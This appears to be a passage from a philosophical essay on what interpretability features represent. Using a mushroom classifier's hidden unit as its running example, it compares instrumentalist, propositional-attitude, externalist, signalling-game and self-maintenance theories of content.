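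Two of Richmond's examples seem to give different results for u. Cells in a mouse's hippocampus correlate with the direction in which the mouse is about to turn, but only because mice move to one side before turning. He concludes that scientists should model the cells in terms of the mouse's location. Likewise, u correlates with poison only because of cap colour, so this example favours describing u as representing *red cap*. The face area also responds to faces only through simpler visual properties, but Richmond accepts the description *face* because scientists want to explain the ability to recognise faces. This example favours *poisonous*. He could accept both descriptions of u as answers to different questions, which is the kind of interest-relativity he shares with Egan.

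Baker and colleagues, whose co-authors include Richmond, similarly say that whether a state counts as a representation may depend on who asks and why.

### SAE features as instruments

The same issue arises when researchers use SAE features without believing in them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, connect this attitude with van Fraassen's constructive empiricism. A constructive empiricist accepts a theory because it gets the observable facts right, without believing its claims about things nobody can observe. A researcher who takes this view of SAEs uses latents to predict and steer a model but leaves open whether they are the model's real concepts.

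They call an explanation *ontologically faithful* if it describes what is really there, and *instrumentally adequate* if it serves its purpose. A "deception feature" is instrumentally adequate if interventions on it reliably have the desired effects. To be ontologically faithful, it would also have to correspond to a real unit of the model's computation. They think much interpretability research implicitly claims faithfulness but demonstrates only adequacy.

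A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers compared the kind of evidence in each paper with the usual meaning of its words. Roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported, often because of verbs such as "encodes". The study doesn't show that these claims are false, or even that the writers intended the stronger reading, since such verbs may just be conventional in the field.

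Joshi and colleagues argue that questions about content still matter on an instrumental reading. A tool that works on one set of texts may fail on another, and predicting when it will fail requires knowing which explanations of its success remain possible. They illustrate this with two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, what a researcher can learn about a feature depends on how she can interact with it, and two explanations that imply the same results for all those interactions are equivalent for her.

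Someone who uses a detector built on u to find poisonous mushrooms may need no theory of content while she keeps to the original photographs. The detector fails where red mushrooms are usually edible, but she could have predicted this from the fact that u responds to colour, whatever u represents. The instrumental reading therefore works well here, provided the user knows what activates u as well as what it is useful for.

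### Attributing beliefs and goals

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, wants researchers to identify which propositions a system represents and whether it treats each one as a goal, a belief or a supposition. Philosophers call these *propositional attitudes*. A list of concepts might include both *humans* and *kill* without showing whether the model represents that it should kill people or that it should spare them. Chalmers proposes that researchers try to build a thought log, which would record a system's attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, a judgement with a probability of 0.8 that a certain move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

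The idea has a precedent in radical interpretation. In 1974, David Lewis imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Donald Davidson's earlier version allowed only facts about behaviour. Chalmers's version for AI starts from a network's structure, weights, activations and history, along with relevant facts about its environment. Karl had his beliefs before anyone interpreted him, so the interpreter has something to find out, and the log could be wrong about it.

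Chalmers looks for a state's content in what causes the state (information) and what the state causes (use), since most philosophical theories of content rely on one or both. He thinks information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and that use works better for those but often leaves the content indeterminate. For u, information suggests the log entry "the cap is red" and use suggests "the mushroom is poisonous". Nobody has yet developed a complete theory that would determine which entry to write down.

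A label can also be wrong because the feature doesn't correspond to a concept at all. Anthropic's researchers found a feature for sycophancy, which is active when the model flatters the user. But one can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the feature may correspond to a disposition of the model rather than to something the model represents. Similarly, experiments that edit a model's "beliefs" may not give it a real belief. After researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it also advised people to travel to Rome to see the tower. But it didn't complete the prompt "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", which suggests that the edit hadn't given the model a robust belief.

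Chalmers uses *generalised* propositional attitudes, which require much less than belief. This lets him avoid the objection that AI systems can't believe anything because belief requires a mind. Even a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal of reaching 70. Thought logging is then possible without a theory of consciousness, but it is also easier to attribute attitudes to systems that could be explained more simply.

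### Content from the surrounding community

Outside facts can help determine content without an interpreter. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet exactly like ours except that the liquid in its rivers, which looks and tastes like water, has a different chemical composition. Your double there says "water" just as you do but refers to the other liquid, even if neither of you knows any chemistry. Externalist views hold that content depends on such outside facts. Chalmers accepts that externalism makes interpretation harder, since a researcher would need to examine a network's surroundings as well as its activations. He suggests that researchers can often use *narrow* content instead, which depends only on what is inside the network, and write something like "the clear liquid around here".

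Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever make externalism central in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). Their main example is an imaginary system that evaluates loan applications and labels one applicant "high risk". They argue that the history of the system's terms and its place in a human community can make this output mean that the applicant is a high risk, even if nothing in the network resembles a human concept of risk. Similarly, people who can't tell an elm from a beech can still refer to elms, because other speakers can tell them apart. Cappelen and Dever think that existing externalist theories focus too much on specifically human features, and try to restate these theories so that they could also apply to AI.

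On this approach, the classifier's output "poisonous" means *poisonous* because the developers took the word from people who use it for poison. No user has to decide this, and a user who thought it meant *ugly* would be wrong. So Cappelen and Dever have a good reply to those who think outside facts make content arbitrary.

It is less clear that the proposal applies to u. Social facts determine what the output means more easily than what the steps leading to it represent, since no community uses u and nobody introduced it as a name for anything. Leading to a word also doesn't seem to be enough to give u the word's content. A doctor may say "measles" because she has noticed a rash, but her perception of the rash doesn't represent measles just because it leads to the word.

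### Signals that need no observer

Some theories try to do without outside interpreters by making content a measurable quantity. One family uses signalling games, which David Lewis introduced in *Convention* (1969). In the simplest game, a sender observes which of two states holds and sends one of two signals. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses one of two acts. Both get a reward if the act fits the state. The signals mean nothing at first. Brian Skyrms showed in *Signals* (2010) that players can arrive at a working system just by repeating whatever was rewarded before, so neither has to understand the other or know that there is a game.

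The earlier layers of the mushroom classifier are like a sender, u is the signal, and the output step is the receiver. Skyrms measures what a signal says about a state by how much it changes the state's probability:

log₂ [P(state given the signal) / P(state)]

When u is 1, the probability of poison rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so the signal carries log₂ 1.8 ≈ 0.85 bits about poison. The probability of a red cap and the probability that the network will answer "poisonous" both rise from 0.5 to 1, so the signal carries 1 bit about each. The signal could therefore mean "the cap is red", "the mushroom is poisonous" or even "answer 'poisonous'".

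For Skyrms, a signal is misleading if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of some other state. How often u misleads then depends on how we divide up the possibilities:

| States | Effect of u = 1 on their probabilities | Misleading activations (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Red cap, other cap | Red cap: 0.5 to 1 | 0 |
| Poisonous, edible | Poisonous: 0.5 to 0.9; edible: 0.5 to 0.1 | 50 |
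| All four combinations of colour and poison | Red and poisonous: 0.45 to 0.9; red and edible: 0.05 to 0.1 | 500 |

In the last row every activation misleads, because u = 1 always raises the probability of two combinations and only one of them can be actual. The network is the same in every row. By choosing the states, the person who sets up the game does much of the interpreting that the theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

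If the rewards depend on poison and not on colour, we have a reason to use the second row. But we need to know what the rewards depend on, and in training they depended directly on the labels. The theory shows that signals can acquire a use without anyone understanding them, but it leaves their content as open as the standard of success.

### Information a system needs to persist

Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert (2018) try to derive the standard from physics in *Semantic information, autonomous agency and non-equilibrium statistical physics*. They count a correlation between a system and its surroundings as semantic information only if the system needs it in order to go on existing. An animal that remembers where it found food will usually live longer than one whose memory no longer matches the location of the food. To measure the difference, one compares the actual system with a version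 in which its correlation with the surroundings has disappeared but everything else starts out the same:

ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

V measures how well the system has maintained itself after a certain time. Kolchinsky and Wolpert base it on entropy because a body keeps to a small range of states only while it is alive. If ΔV is zero, the correlation doesn't help the system persist. If ΔV is positive, the amount of semantic information is the smallest amount of correlation that would preserve the actual V.

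Whether u carries semantic information depends on what we count as the network's persistence. If we mean that its weights stay on a disk, shuffling u's activations among the photographs would not affect the disk, so ΔV would be zero and u would carry no semantic information.

Now suppose the owner deletes the network if its accuracy drops below 80%. Shuffling the activations would reduce its accuracy to 50%, so she would delete it, and ΔV is positive. To reach 80%, u needs only about 0.28 of the 0.53 bits it carries about poison. But u gets this information through cap colour, so it would have to match the colour on 87.5% of the photographs, which takes about 0.46 bits about colour. The measure has excluded information that makes no difference to survival, but both colour and poison are still candidates for what u represents.

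The explanation now also depends on the owner, who keeps the network because she reads its outputs as answers about poison. If she read them as answers about colour, the network would survive by being right about colour instead. Kolchinsky and Wolpert don't mention interpreters in their definition, but this network's interpreter determines what it must do to survive.

Their proposal fits living things better, because an organism's survival doesn't usually depend on anyone's opinion of it. Ramstead and colleagues also start from self-maintenance when they assign content to an organism's internal states, and they call the result a fictionalism centred on the organism rather than the scientist. A network that steered a robot to its charging station would be more like an organism than the mushroom classifier is. If the network's information about the station were scrambled, the robot would soon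 run out of power, whatever anybody thought of it. But if a green light always marked the station, the robot would get there equally well whether its states represented the station or the light.
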